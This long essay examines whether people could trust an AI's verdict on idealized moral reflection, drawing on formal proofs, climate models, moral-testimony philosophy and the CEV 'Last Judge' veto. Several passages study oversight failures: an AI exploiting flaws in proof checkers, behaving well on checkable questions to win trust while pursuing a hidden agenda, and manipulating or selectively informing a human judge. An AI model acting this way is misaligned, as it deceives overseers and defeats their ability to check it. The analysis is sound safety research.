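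The statement is short. The zeta function equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at inputs whose real part is exactly 1/2. Experts had vetted the Lean version in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described that version more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the Mathlib version exactly.

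A theorem can be written in Lean in a way that looks right but is false. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gave an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A two-line Lean version that lets a, b and c be any natural numbers is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Buzzard also found that, of the roughly 290 papers with Lean code that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

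The checking software had failed only months earlier, in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. The disproof was false, but it passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, a checker written independently by another programmer. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator, de Moura, traced this to two unrelated bugs. He concluded that independent checkers are still worthwhile, since a false proof had to exploit a separate bug in each. But the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

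The episode also shows why a good record may not be enough. Lean had earned its reputation mostly by checking proofs from people who were trying to get them right. An AI that searches for anything the kernel will accept may find flaws that honest users would never encounter.

Lean's developers responded by adding checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, assuming ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under heavy human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still contain a bug, so the developers also made a version in another programming language (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

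The Riemann proof passed all these checkers. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and that nanoda checked about 1.5 million definitions and theorems and found no error. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which six kernels accepted. People are taking longer to understand the proof. Rubinstein's guide to it, a 265-page draft written with AI help, still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

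People can be right to accept an AI's result even when nobody can follow the computation behind it. They need a statement of the result that they can read and a checker that works regardless of the AI's motives.

### Trust without proof

Climate models have no such checker. A model divides the atmosphere and oceans into cells, often about 100 kilometers wide, and repeatedly calculates how heat, air and water move between them over simulated centuries. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to someone who doesn't know all the parts of it that matter to whether the result is justified, and essentially opaque if human limits mean that person could never know them all. A climate simulation is essentially opaque, and following every step would not be enough to show that its result is right. Clouds are smaller than the cells, so modelers represent them with approximate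 formulas, and a poor formula gives a wrong climate even if all the arithmetic is correct.

One reason to trust climate models is that their core equations come from physics that scientists have tested elsewhere, such as the conservation of energy. Another is that the models have made predictions that came true. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, James Hansen and colleagues used a model to forecast that the planet would cool by about half a degree Celsius, and temperatures then fell by roughly that much. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) examined 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did after they adjusted for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate.

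Forecasts like these are better evidence than a match with temperatures the modelers already knew, because modelers adjust uncertain formulas until a model's climate looks realistic. Researchers can also test models on the distant past. Jiang Zhu and colleagues (2020) ran a leading American model, CESM2, on the climate of about 50 million years ago. The model produced tropical land temperatures above 55°C, too hot for plants to photosynthesize, although fossils show that rainforest grew there. Zhu's team concluded that the model warms too much when carbon dioxide rises.

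Such failures help scientists decide which results to trust. Many climate models produce a second band of heavy rain over the Pacific, south of the equator, where none exists for most of the year. This error is a reason to doubt their forecasts of tropical rainfall, but a much weaker reason to doubt their forecasts of global temperature.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek turned this kind of reasoning into a general account in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). Their view, computational reliabilism, is that people are justified in believing a simulation's result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four kinds of evidence for reliability:

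- tests of whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results fit the world
- checks that the result survives changes in the model's assumptions
- the record of similar simulations, including failures
- the knowledge of experts who build and interpret the model.

Nobody has to see through the whole computation.

This account faces an objection that Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised in 1998 against reliabilism in general. The process behind any result belongs to many types, and each type may have a different success rate. Suppose an AI answers 99% of factual questions correctly and matches people's considered answers to 90% of everyday moral questions. Its verdict on what people would value after a thousand years of reflection is an answer from this AI, an answer to a moral question, and an answer about a process nobody has observed. The success rates for the first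 two types are high, but nobody knows the rate for the third.

Climate scientists can partly answer this objection. Physics gives them reasons to think carbon dioxide will trap heat in 2100 the same way it did in 1990, so a success in one case is evidence about the other. An AI's designers would need a comparable theory of which moral questions are alike.

### What a computed reflection has to go on

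| Support | Riemann proof | Climate models | Computed reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed question | One short statement in a vetted library | Quantities that instruments can measure | Competing definitions of the reflection |
| Way to check the answer | A kernel checks every step | Records of past climate and later observations | None for long-distance verdicts |
| Theory behind the method | Logic and standard axioms | Physics, with approximations | No accepted theory of how values change over very long reflection |
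| Known failures | Bugs in the checkers | Errors such as misplaced tropical rain | Few, because nobody sees the right answer |

Agreeing on a question is harder than it looks, even within mathematics, because some formal statements are very long. Buzzard writes on the Xena blog that one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, uses more than 10,000 lines of new code. The formal statement of another theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked some of the hardest definitions. He thought the strongest evidence that the statement was right was that an AI system had proved it, since a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false.

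A definition of idealized reflection would get no such support. Almost any set of rules for changing a simulated person's mind produces some final opinion, so producing one is no evidence that a definition is right. Christiano's construction is almost as precise as computer code, but precision alone can't show that it captures what people mean by reflecting well.

Translating ordinary language into formal language adds to the difficulty. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish between proving a statement that someone has already translated faithfully into Lean and translating a whole text without changing its meaning. They argue that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. People can still translate particular sentences correctly, as they did with the Riemann hypothesis.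 But number theorists agree about what that hypothesis means, whereas two people who want an AI to find out what humanity would value "if we were more the people we wished we were" may mean different things by that phrase.

People can test some of what goes into a verdict. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, propose judging AIs by standards outside human approval, such as forecasting scores for factual accuracy. If an AI's verdict about farming depended on a prediction of how cheap cultured meat will become, people could check its record on similar predictions. But when people disagree about the goal itself, such as whether a school should aim at high earnings or good citizenship, Kazeev and Phan treat the choice as a legitimate trade-off with no external score.

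### Testing on moral history

History is the nearest substitute for observations. Opinion about slavery, punishment and the status of women has changed greatly, so researchers can give an AI only older texts and test whether it predicts the change. If it does, people might trust its predictions about future changes more.

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of this kind, built from texts written between 1221 and 2022. For each of nine centuries, the researchers trained language models on that century's writings to stand in for its people, then used each model's answers to moral questions to summarize its values as 19 numbers. In the PG-Predict task, an AI learns the preferences of one century after another and scores higher the closer its own values come to those of later centuries.

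Qiu and colleagues compared algorithms that adopt the latest preferences with algorithms that project past trends forward. Projection did better under one training method, with a best score of 29.5 against 23.3, and slightly worse under another, at 31.3 against 31.7. The highest score on this test of forecasting therefore came from an algorithm that made no forecast. Qiu and colleagues call their results exploratory and say that the stand-in models had a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values.

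The stand-ins were also exposed to later knowledge, because each began as Llama 3, a model already trained on modern text, and a second modern model had cleaned up the old writings and put them into modern English. More training on old prose may change a model's style without removing what it learned from modern text. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* that such training produced imitations that fooled an automated judge, but people could still tell them from authentic historical text.

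A cleaner method is to train a model from scratch on nothing later than a chosen date. The talk *Vintage Large Language Models* gave these models their name, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several with cutoffs between 1875 and 1930. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest, talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English text meant to stop at the end of 1930. Some later material got past the filters, including information about the Second World War and the United Nations. Modern Claude models also helped train talkie to hold conversations. These leaks matter because a model trained on even a little text about later moral change may be reproducing that text when it appears to predict the change.

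Vintage models do pick up old attitudes. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports that a model trained only on Polish texts from before 1918 produced a stock antisemitic figure from the newspapers of the time when its developers gave it the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia". In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared talkie with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on twelve moral questions, including contraception, the death penalty and marriage between people of different races, and the two models gave opposing answers to ten. The researchers had chosen contested questions, so this result doesn't measure moral change in general. They also asked for quick judgments. The answers show where reflection might start in 1930, but a test of idealized reflection would require working out its conclusions.

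If a leak-free AI correctly predicted how opinion on all twelve questions would change, the testers would still have to assume that later opinion is what reflection on the earlier views would have produced before they could count this as success. Researchers can measure a direction of change without that assumption. Leach et al. (2023), in *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern*, found that over the 19th and 20th centuries, English words for moral concern became more closely associated with words for people, animals and the environment. They take this as support for common views of moral progress. But values also change because of wars, new technology, migration and propaganda, and an AI could predict those changes even if it had learned nothing about good reasoning.

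Eugenics shows the danger of judging an AI's moral predictions by what people later believed. An AI trained on texts up to 1880 would have scored well in 1920 if it had predicted that many educated people would come to favor sterilizing those they considered unfit. By 2000 the same prediction would have looked like a moral disaster. Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as value-neutral because it assumes no particular direction of progress, yet PG-Predict gives more weight to centuries further ahead and treats their values as the "ground truth". This makes present values the final standard, so an AI that correctly saw a moral mistake nearly everyone still makes would lose points for it.

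The test may therefore do little to separate good reflection from good social forecasting. Suppose an AI that can work out idealized reflection would pass 80% of the time, and one that only forecasts public opinion would pass 75% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 1.07, so a pass would be almost no evidence that the AI understands reflection. The test also has little history to draw on. Qiu and colleagues point out that real data contains only one course of human history, and well over 90% of their own documents are in English.

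Testers can reduce the circularity by using moral views that rested on factual mistakes. When Yakura and colleagues asked talkie about marriage between people of different races, its answer described such marriages as "unsuccessful" because differences of race prevent harmony. That reason is a claim about how marriages turn out, and evidence can refute it whatever anyone thinks about race. Testers could show an AI the later evidence, ask whether people who held the view for that reason would give it up, and compare its prediction with what real people did when they learned the facts. This would test how well the AI predicts the effect of knowing more, which is one part of idealized reflection. But people who agree on all the facts may still change what they care about over centuries of thought, and predictions of those changes can be checked only against what later people happened to believe.

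## Deferring to a moral expert who cannot be checked

Many philosophers see something wrong with relying on moral testimony, which means taking a moral belief on someone else's word. Yet people know most things because someone told them. A patient who trusts her doctor that a lump is harmless couldn't interpret the tissue sample herself, and nobody thinks less of her for trusting the doctor. If people could treat an AI like a good doctor, they could accept its verdict about ideal reflection on its word alone.

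Alison Hills gave a much-discussed example in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realized that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it. Taking the friend's word would seem sensible if she had asked which wild mushrooms are poisonous. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2012), Howell imagined an app that answers moral questions as readily as Google Maps gives directions. Many people who follow Google Maps without question would hesitate to follow such an app.

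An AI's verdict predicts what people would conclude, so it is not quite moral testimony. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) describes a couple, Tom and Sara, who wonder whether to ask Tom's richer parents to pay more for their wedding than Sara's. If they ask a friend whether Tom's parents would mind, they want a psychological fact, but if they already know the parents wouldn't mind and ask whether the request is fair, they want a moral judgment. An AI that says people would give up farming animals after long reflection is answering a psychological question, though an unusually hard one. Its report becomes moral testimony when people infer from it that farming animals is wrong.

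### What deference might lack

Hills explains this by saying that Eleanor gives up moral understanding, a set of abilities such as following an explanation of why an act is wrong and giving one in your own words. Hills thinks understanding is so important that adults have strong reasons not to trust moral testimony at all. They may still take moral advice, which for Hills means using other people's opinions to guide their own thinking. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports a similar view about AI, that artificial moral advisors should help people reflect and not act as arbiters.

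Eleanor knows that eating meat is wrong but not why, so she can't work out whether the rule covers oysters or meat grown from cells. A government that acted on an AI's verdict about farming without knowing the reasons for it would have the same problem, so it would have to go back to the AI with every new case.

But the verdict can be true even if people don't understand why. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) replies to Hills that relying on testimony may be less than ideal but still no worse than ignoring it. Sliwa adds that testimony can provide understanding, since a friend can explain that an act is wrong because it is cruel, just as a textbook can explain physics. An AI could do the same when its verdict is close enough to people's current views that they can follow the reasons. When no one can grasp the reasons, rejecting the verdict won't help people understand them either.

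Sarah McGrath's explanation is more damaging to an AI's verdict. In *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009), she argued that people have no independent way to tell whose moral judgment is reliable. Anyone can check a weather forecaster by looking out of the window, but to check a moral adviser, people have to reason about the same moral questions themselves. McGrath returned to the subject in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). Moral realists think there are moral facts, some of them hard to discover. If so, some people should be better at discovering them, and deferring to those people should seem no stranger than deferring to a geographer.

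*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues instead that moral deference causes unease because the adviser is usually no better placed to answer than the person asking, and deferring to an equal is odd on any subject. If so, deferring to a greatly superior AI would be unobjectionable, but people would first need evidence that it was superior.

### The case for deferring

Sliwa thinks moral testimony is no more problematic than any other kind. In one of her examples, Susan's friends keep playing pranks on a new girl, and Susan can't decide whether this is teasing or bullying. She asks someone outside the group because she knows she will make excuses for her friends. Thinking longer on her own might only lead her to more excuses. Other people ask for advice because the adviser has more practice. Sliwa compares recognizing unfairness to reading X-rays, which doctors learn by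 seeing many of them.

Sliwa argues that the famous examples seem odd for reasons other than the deference itself. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is shockingly ignorant, but given his ignorance, he is right to ask. A woman who asks her mother about every hard choice so that she can blame her mother later is avoiding responsibility. Eleanor's mistake is to settle a controversial question by asking one person, when an equally sensible friend might have said the opposite. Sliwa compares Eleanor to the owner of a painting that may or may not be a Monet. If the experts are split, the owner can't settle the matter by picking one of them.

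This last point weakens the case for trusting an AI, even though Sliwa is defending moral testimony. People would most want a verdict about ideal reflection on questions where thoughtful people disagree, which is where Sliwa says testimony is unreliable. If two AIs gave opposite verdicts about animal farming, the public would be in the position of the painting's owner.

Sliwa's answer to McGrath is that people can't independently check their own moral judgment either, so the lack of a check on an adviser is no reason to prefer their own judgment. People also can't test anyone's eyesight without relying on their own senses, yet they believe what others report seeing. They need only some reason to think the adviser is reliable on the question. Such reasons are easy to find for a friend, who learned right and wrong in roughly the same way and has faced similar choices, often in plain view. An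 AI learned differently, and nobody has watched it, or anyone else, get a thousand-year reflection right. Sliwa's argument shows that people should also doubt their own guesses about such a reflection, but that doesn't make the AI's guess more reliable.

In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch argues that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimize their risk of doing wrong. He thinks this duty can make deferring to a moral expert admirable and even obligatory, although he agrees that something about such deference is fishy. Suppose an official judges a certain kind of case correctly 70% of the time, and an adviser does so 90% of the time. By deferring to the adviser, the official cuts her chance of wronging someone from 30% to 10%. If she refuses because she wants to act on her own understanding, other people bear the extra risk.

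To apply Enoch's principle to an AI, the official has to estimate how reliable it is. Suppose the AI would be right 95% of the time if its designers had defined ideal reflection well, but only 40% of the time if they had defined it badly. The official, who is right 70% of the time, should then defer only if she is at least about 55% confident in the definition. The principle doesn't help her decide whether to be that confident. She should also consider how bad the mistakes would be, since an adviser who makes fewer mistakes may make worse ones. And if every official defers to the same AI, they will all make the same mistakes.

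Harman (2019) speculates in *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far* that false moral testimony can't justify a false moral belief, because the hearer always has evidence against it. If so, the official couldn't defend doing something terrible on an AI's word by saying that her belief was justified. But she would also have what looked like evidence against a correct verdict that overturned her present views, so she couldn't tell which verdicts to reject by checking whether she had evidence against them.

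### Five kinds of evidence about experts

Only people who already know the answers to hard moral questions can recognize a moral expert, and they don't need one. Michael Cholbi set out this credentials problem in 2007 and thought it insurmountable. He also argued that a moral expert must be motivated by her own moral judgments, but that laypeople couldn't use this to identify experts. Even if people saw an AI act on everything it says about morality, this wouldn't show that it was an expert, because fanatics also act on their moral views. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, adds that experts need to know moral theory to advise others. Laypeople would find an AI's moral theory at least as hard to assess as its verdict.

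People face a similar problem with experts in any subject. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five possible sources of evidence.

The first is the experts' arguments. Laypeople often can't judge the premises, but they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as a modest sign of expertise. He is more wary of quick, smooth replies, because a skilled debater can produce them without knowing the subject. An AI can fluently defend almost any position, so its fluency is almost no evidence of expertise. Unanswered objections still count against it, especially if a rival AI is looking for them.

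Agreement among experts is the second source. Like a second check on a verdict, a second expert adds less when her opinion depends on the first's. Goldman uses Bayes' theorem to show that a disciple who believes whatever the first expert believes adds nothing, and neither do a thousand disciples. The second opinion adds support only if

P(second agrees, if the first believes it and it is true) > P(second agrees, if the first believes it and it is false).

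AIs that learned from much of the same text may be more like disciples than independent experts, so their agreement could be worth little.

Third, laypeople can look at what other experts think of an expert, including her degrees and professional licenses. Goldman treats these as another form of agreement, since examiners pass candidates who have learned the methods and facts they consider fundamental. Nobody is qualified to examine an AI on the outcome of ideal reflection. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early system, MedEthEx, that learned from a medical ethicist's rulings on sample cases. It could at best approximate that ethicist's advice, and it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so its developers first had to choose which ethicist it would learn from.

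Goldman distinguishes knowing the answers in a field from knowing the arguments and evidence that researchers have offered for them. Examiners could still usefully certify the second kind of knowledge. For example, moral philosophers could test whether an AI knows the arguments about animal farming and represents each side fairly. An AI with that knowledge would be an expert in what Goldman calls a weak sense, but may still be wrong about the answer.

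The fourth source is evidence of interests and biases. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavorable conclusions in 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits and 5% of those funded by drug companies. Laypeople can often find out who paid for a study even if they can't follow it. They can also ask whether an AI's developer would profit from a verdict, or whether the verdict would give the AI more power. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what laypeople should do when every available expert may have interests that differ from theirs. That could easily happen with AI, since competing developers all gain when the public trusts AI advice.

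An AI can also be biased without having anything to gain. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes tests in which language models favored inaction over action more strongly than people do. Unlike people, the models also favored one answer over the other when asked yes-or-no questions. Findings like these are good reasons to trust an AI less. Finding no bias would be a weaker reason to trust it more, because an unbiased adviser can still be wrong.

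Goldman thinks the fifth source, an expert's track record, may be the best. In 2001, only someone who knew astronomy could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Laypeople who see an astronomer repeatedly proved right can conclude that she knows things they don't. They can't check a track record this way for verdicts about ideal reflection, because they will never be able to observe whether such a verdict was right.

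Laypeople judging an AI's verdict can look for unanswered objections and signs of bias, but these mostly help them reject bad advisers. They have much less evidence that could show an adviser is good. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* casts doubt on whether laypeople can reliably improve their judgment by assessing rival experts, even when the experts are human.

### How good the advice seems

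Many people already think AI gives good moral advice. Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with that of *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Laypeople who didn't know which advice came from the AI rated the AI's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) ran a similar comparison with an older model, GPT-4. They used 20 dilemmas that the column had published after the model's release, and showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it could match his style. The raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. Choosing between two unlabeled replies, the raters preferred the AI's 57% of the time. The ethics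 experts preferred it 55.5% of the time, but there were so few of them that this preference could easily be chance.

In a second experiment, with 642 people, the researchers varied what participants knew:

| What participants saw | Share of choices favoring AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only, with a choice between a human expert and an AI | 27.4% |
| Both replies, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both replies, without their sources | 53.7% |

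Part of the first increase may come from a change in the question. People who saw only the dilemma said whose advice they would prefer, while the others said which reply was more useful. The difference between the last two rows shows that people rated the same advice lower when they knew an AI had written it.

These ratings measure what readers think of the advice, so they aren't a track record like an astronomer's, whose predictions can be checked against the sky. The academics and clergy had no answer key either. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were judging the writing along with the substance. Writing style can matter a great deal. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) found that 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral reasoning above that of humans when they didn't know the source.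 A published response, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the difference to style.

Agreeing with people also seems to make an adviser look better. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues entered participants in a real lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers. The AI also affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for humans. People who saw their adviser as more agreeable also saw it as less manipulative. High ratings from people are therefore a poor test of a verdict that may contradict their own views.

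The high ratings had no detectable effect on how much people donated. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were not statistically significant. AI can change moral opinions in other settings. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), about a third of participants reversed their judgment of a moral dilemma after reading an AI's counterargument. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) found that conversations with an AI built around a moral principle moved people toward that principle. But changing people's opinions is no better evidence that an adviser is right than being popular is.

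Maier and colleagues also found that the AI's advice depended on how they asked for it. When they asked the model the donation question directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged about £37, almost the same as human advisers suggested. Anyone who tested the model with direct questions would have learned little about the advice it gave to real people. Advice can also change when a model is updated. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian, or more favorable to harming some people for a greater total benefit, from one version to the next. One version's track record may therefore not apply to a later version.

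### Whether success elsewhere counts

An AI can have no track record on ideal reflection itself, so people can only hope to infer its reliability from questions with known answers. Sinhababu's *The reliable route from nonmoral evidence to moral conclusions* describes a way to do this. Researchers sort the psychological processes that produce beliefs into types, measure how often each type produces true beliefs, and use that rate to estimate the probability that that type's moral conclusions are true. If careful reasoning is right 90% of the time on questions that anyone can check, that supports a moral belief produced by the same kind of reasoning.

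This view has some merit. Besides forecasting facts such as the price of cultured meat, an AI may be better than people at finding contradictions and remembering relevant cases. These abilities would help in any long reflection, and an AI without them would be a poor guide to one.

Some philosophers use a similar argument to defend their own moral intuitions. *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* (Rini) examines the claim that doubts about ordinary people's moral intuitions needn't extend to trained philosophers, just as laypeople's mistakes about physics don't discredit physicists. But physicists learn partly by making predictions that experiments can refute. Neither philosophers nor AIs get that kind of correction when they judge how much an animal's pain matters compared with a person's.

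An AI might also behave differently when nobody can check its answers. An AI trying to gain people's trust would have reason to answer checkable questions accurately, whatever it planned to say about uncheckable ones. A human adviser with a hidden agenda could do the same, but people usually have more evidence about a human adviser's motives.

A long record therefore supports a moral verdict only up to a point. Suppose people start with these beliefs about an AI:

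| What the AI is good at | Before seeing its record | After a near-perfect record on checkable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable questions and ideal reflection | 20% | 33% |
| Checkable questions only | 40% | 67% |
| Neither | 40% | About 0% |

The AI's record of correct answers rules out general incompetence, which raises confidence that it understands ideal reflection from 20% to 33%. Another million correct answers would not raise that confidence further, because a competent AI would give them whether or not it understood ideal reflection.

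To get past 33%, people would need evidence that skill carries over from one kind of question to the other. They could ask the AI to predict how particular people's moral views will change after a week of study, and then after a year, and compare the predictions with what those people come to think. If its accuracy fell from 90% at a week to 75% at a year, that would be a strong reason to distrust its predictions about a thousand years. If its accuracy held steady, people would have a better reason to trust it than any record in mathematics or medicine could give them, but they would still be assuming that a thousand years of reflection works much like one year of it.

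## Letting people inspect the answer and stop it

People who can't show that an AI's verdict is right may still be able to see that something is badly wrong with it. The verdict determines what sort of future the AI would try to bring about, so someone could look at that future before the AI starts work on it. Yudkowsky considered this in 2004, when he asked what would happen if his extrapolation ran exactly as designed but harmed people. The programmers might appoint a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the extrapolated outcome and return one bit, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop.

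Yudkowsky did not settle whether the programmers should let someone inspect the answer and stop it. His general safety rule was to trust nothing until you see that it works better than you do. The programmers should therefore not start the AI irrevocably until they had verified that it was much better than they were at checking whether such an AI works sensibly. He expected a future theory of safe AI to include a way to verify this, and thought the theory might require a Last Judge, his term for such a person.

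Yudkowsky questioned whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagined Americans in 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but even most of them would have recoiled from marriages between people of different races, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to them. He thought that even a good far future was certain to contain something that would horrify people today. A horrified judge therefore can't easily tell whether she has found a fault in the AI or a moral improvement she doesn't yet understand.

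In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an extrapolation concludes that nobody should steer babies toward becoming ordinary adults, because nothing in a six-month-old's mind aims at becoming one. The judge would see grieving parents, read a sophisticated philosophical defense of the policy, and have to decide whether to shut down the AI. Yudkowsky did not expect this outcome, but he thought that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would get at least one wrong.

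### The ancient Greeks' dilemma

Looking at CEV's output helps designers find faults, but it also tempts them to replace a good answer with one they like better. In an Arbital thought experiment, the ancient Greeks invent superintelligence. If they had programmed in their own values, they would have asked for glorious deaths in combat. Suppose they instead built CEV and were horrified to see that it produced a future without such deaths. They might be tempted to override it, which would defeat the purpose of building CEV. But if they refused to look in order to avoid that temptation, an unnoticed flaw might lead the AI to turn their world into paperclips.

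Letting people see the answer could also break up an agreement. Arbital compares CEV to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree to let an AI work it out by sound statistical reasoning. They will accept this more easily before the AI announces a figure. People with opposed moral views might likewise support the same idealization procedure while each side expects to win, and the losing side might withdraw its support once it saw the answer.

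Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* discusses a similar check, in which a separate question-answering AI describes what the acting AI will do. According to *Superintelligence 15*, part of a reading guide to the book, the acting AI might also preview its own plans. *Superintelligence 25*, from the same guide, says that a preview might make a project's sponsors less willing to defer to CEV, but that this drawback is tiny compared with the benefit of preventing a catastrophe.

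That reply is convincing for failures that any judge would recognize. An ancient Greek wouldn't need modern values to notice that paperclips had replaced all the people. The reply is less convincing when the judge's objection depends on values that may be mistaken. *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* argues that most people would do worse by their own standards if they locked in their current morals, and *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* gives the example of Romans fixing their morals for the next 2,000 years. A single veto wouldn't do this, but if people keep rejecting verdicts until one agrees with them, the effect is much the same as locking in their current morals.

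### Why only one bit

Yudkowsky summed up his limit on the programmers as "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He thought they would be taking over the world if they edited the result, but would leave humanity no worse off than before if they refused to run it.

Bits measure how much the programmers steer the outcome. Choosing one of n options takes log₂(n) bits, so choosing between two takes one. Yudkowsky would let the programmers try at least three versions of CEV, which he counted as about 1.6 bits of influence over the future. He urged extreme reluctance to let them try sixteen, which would give them four bits, because they could keep looking until they found a future that suited them especially well.

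Arbital suggests a way to enforce the limit. One volunteer looks at the output and sends a 1 or a 0, and if the answer is 0, nothing else reaches the programmers. The volunteer could, for example, sit in a room with explosives that go off on a 0. The programmers could then never learn what the volunteer disliked, so they couldn't adjust the procedure to remove it. But they also couldn't learn what to repair, which was one of the main reasons for looking. The explosives also give a volunteer who wants to live a strong reason to answer 1.

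The channel restricts what leaves the room but doesn't protect the volunteer from what is inside. Arbital warns that a simulated future could contain material that hijacks the mind of anyone who views it. An AI might also win the volunteer's approval through ordinary persuasion.

Even an honest AI might fail to show the judge what matters. Nobody can inspect a whole future, so the AI has to select parts of it. *Superintelligence 25* points out that if people's values are too subtle for the AI to learn properly, it probably can't pick out the parts of the future they would reject. Suppose an AI never learned that people want real friends and not convincing imitations. It might show the judge many happy people enjoying one another's company without mentioning that most of the friends have no feelings, so the judge would see nothing wrong.

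### Distance, and the difference between "stop" and "do this"

A judge can do less with a verdict the more distant it is, meaning the harder it would be to explain to people as they are now. Yudkowsky's measure of distance also includes how firm the steps of the extrapolation are. At medium distance, the judge would need a long education, which might leave her thinking unlike the people she was supposed to represent. At long distance, she would understand nothing, so she could only approve blindly or reject everything strange.

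Yudkowsky responded by giving distant volitions more power to forbid than to direct. In his example, an 80% chance that people will later crave cheesecake might not justify giving them more of it, but would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

A warning against one course closes off much less of the future than an instruction to follow one. If humanity has 1,000 possible courses, the warning leaves 999 open, while the instruction leaves only one. A mistaken warning therefore usually does much less harm, and people can reasonably act on a warning with weaker evidence. But the wording of a verdict doesn't settle which kind it is. "Don't let people go on governing themselves" sounds like a warning, but it would rule out most of the futures people might choose.

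Yudkowsky soon doubted that these rules belonged in the first version of CEV. He worried that requiring too much agreement for positive changes would make it hard to replace the programmers' original design with a better one. He could still imagine handing the world to an incomprehensible volition if there were a comprehensible reason for doing so. A judge might be able to assess that reason even if she couldn't assess the verdict. But Yudkowsky also guessed that CEV would hurt people by even displaying its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. Designers who followed both ideas would need to show the judge enough to justify trust while hiding the reasoning from everyone else.

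### What a veto gains and loses

An invented example shows how a fallible judge changes the odds. Suppose nine in ten verdicts are right, and the judge rejects 40% of right verdicts and 80% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 verdicts, the results would be:

| Verdict | Judge approves | Judge stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 540 | 360 | 900 |
| Wrong | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 560 | 440 | 1,000 |

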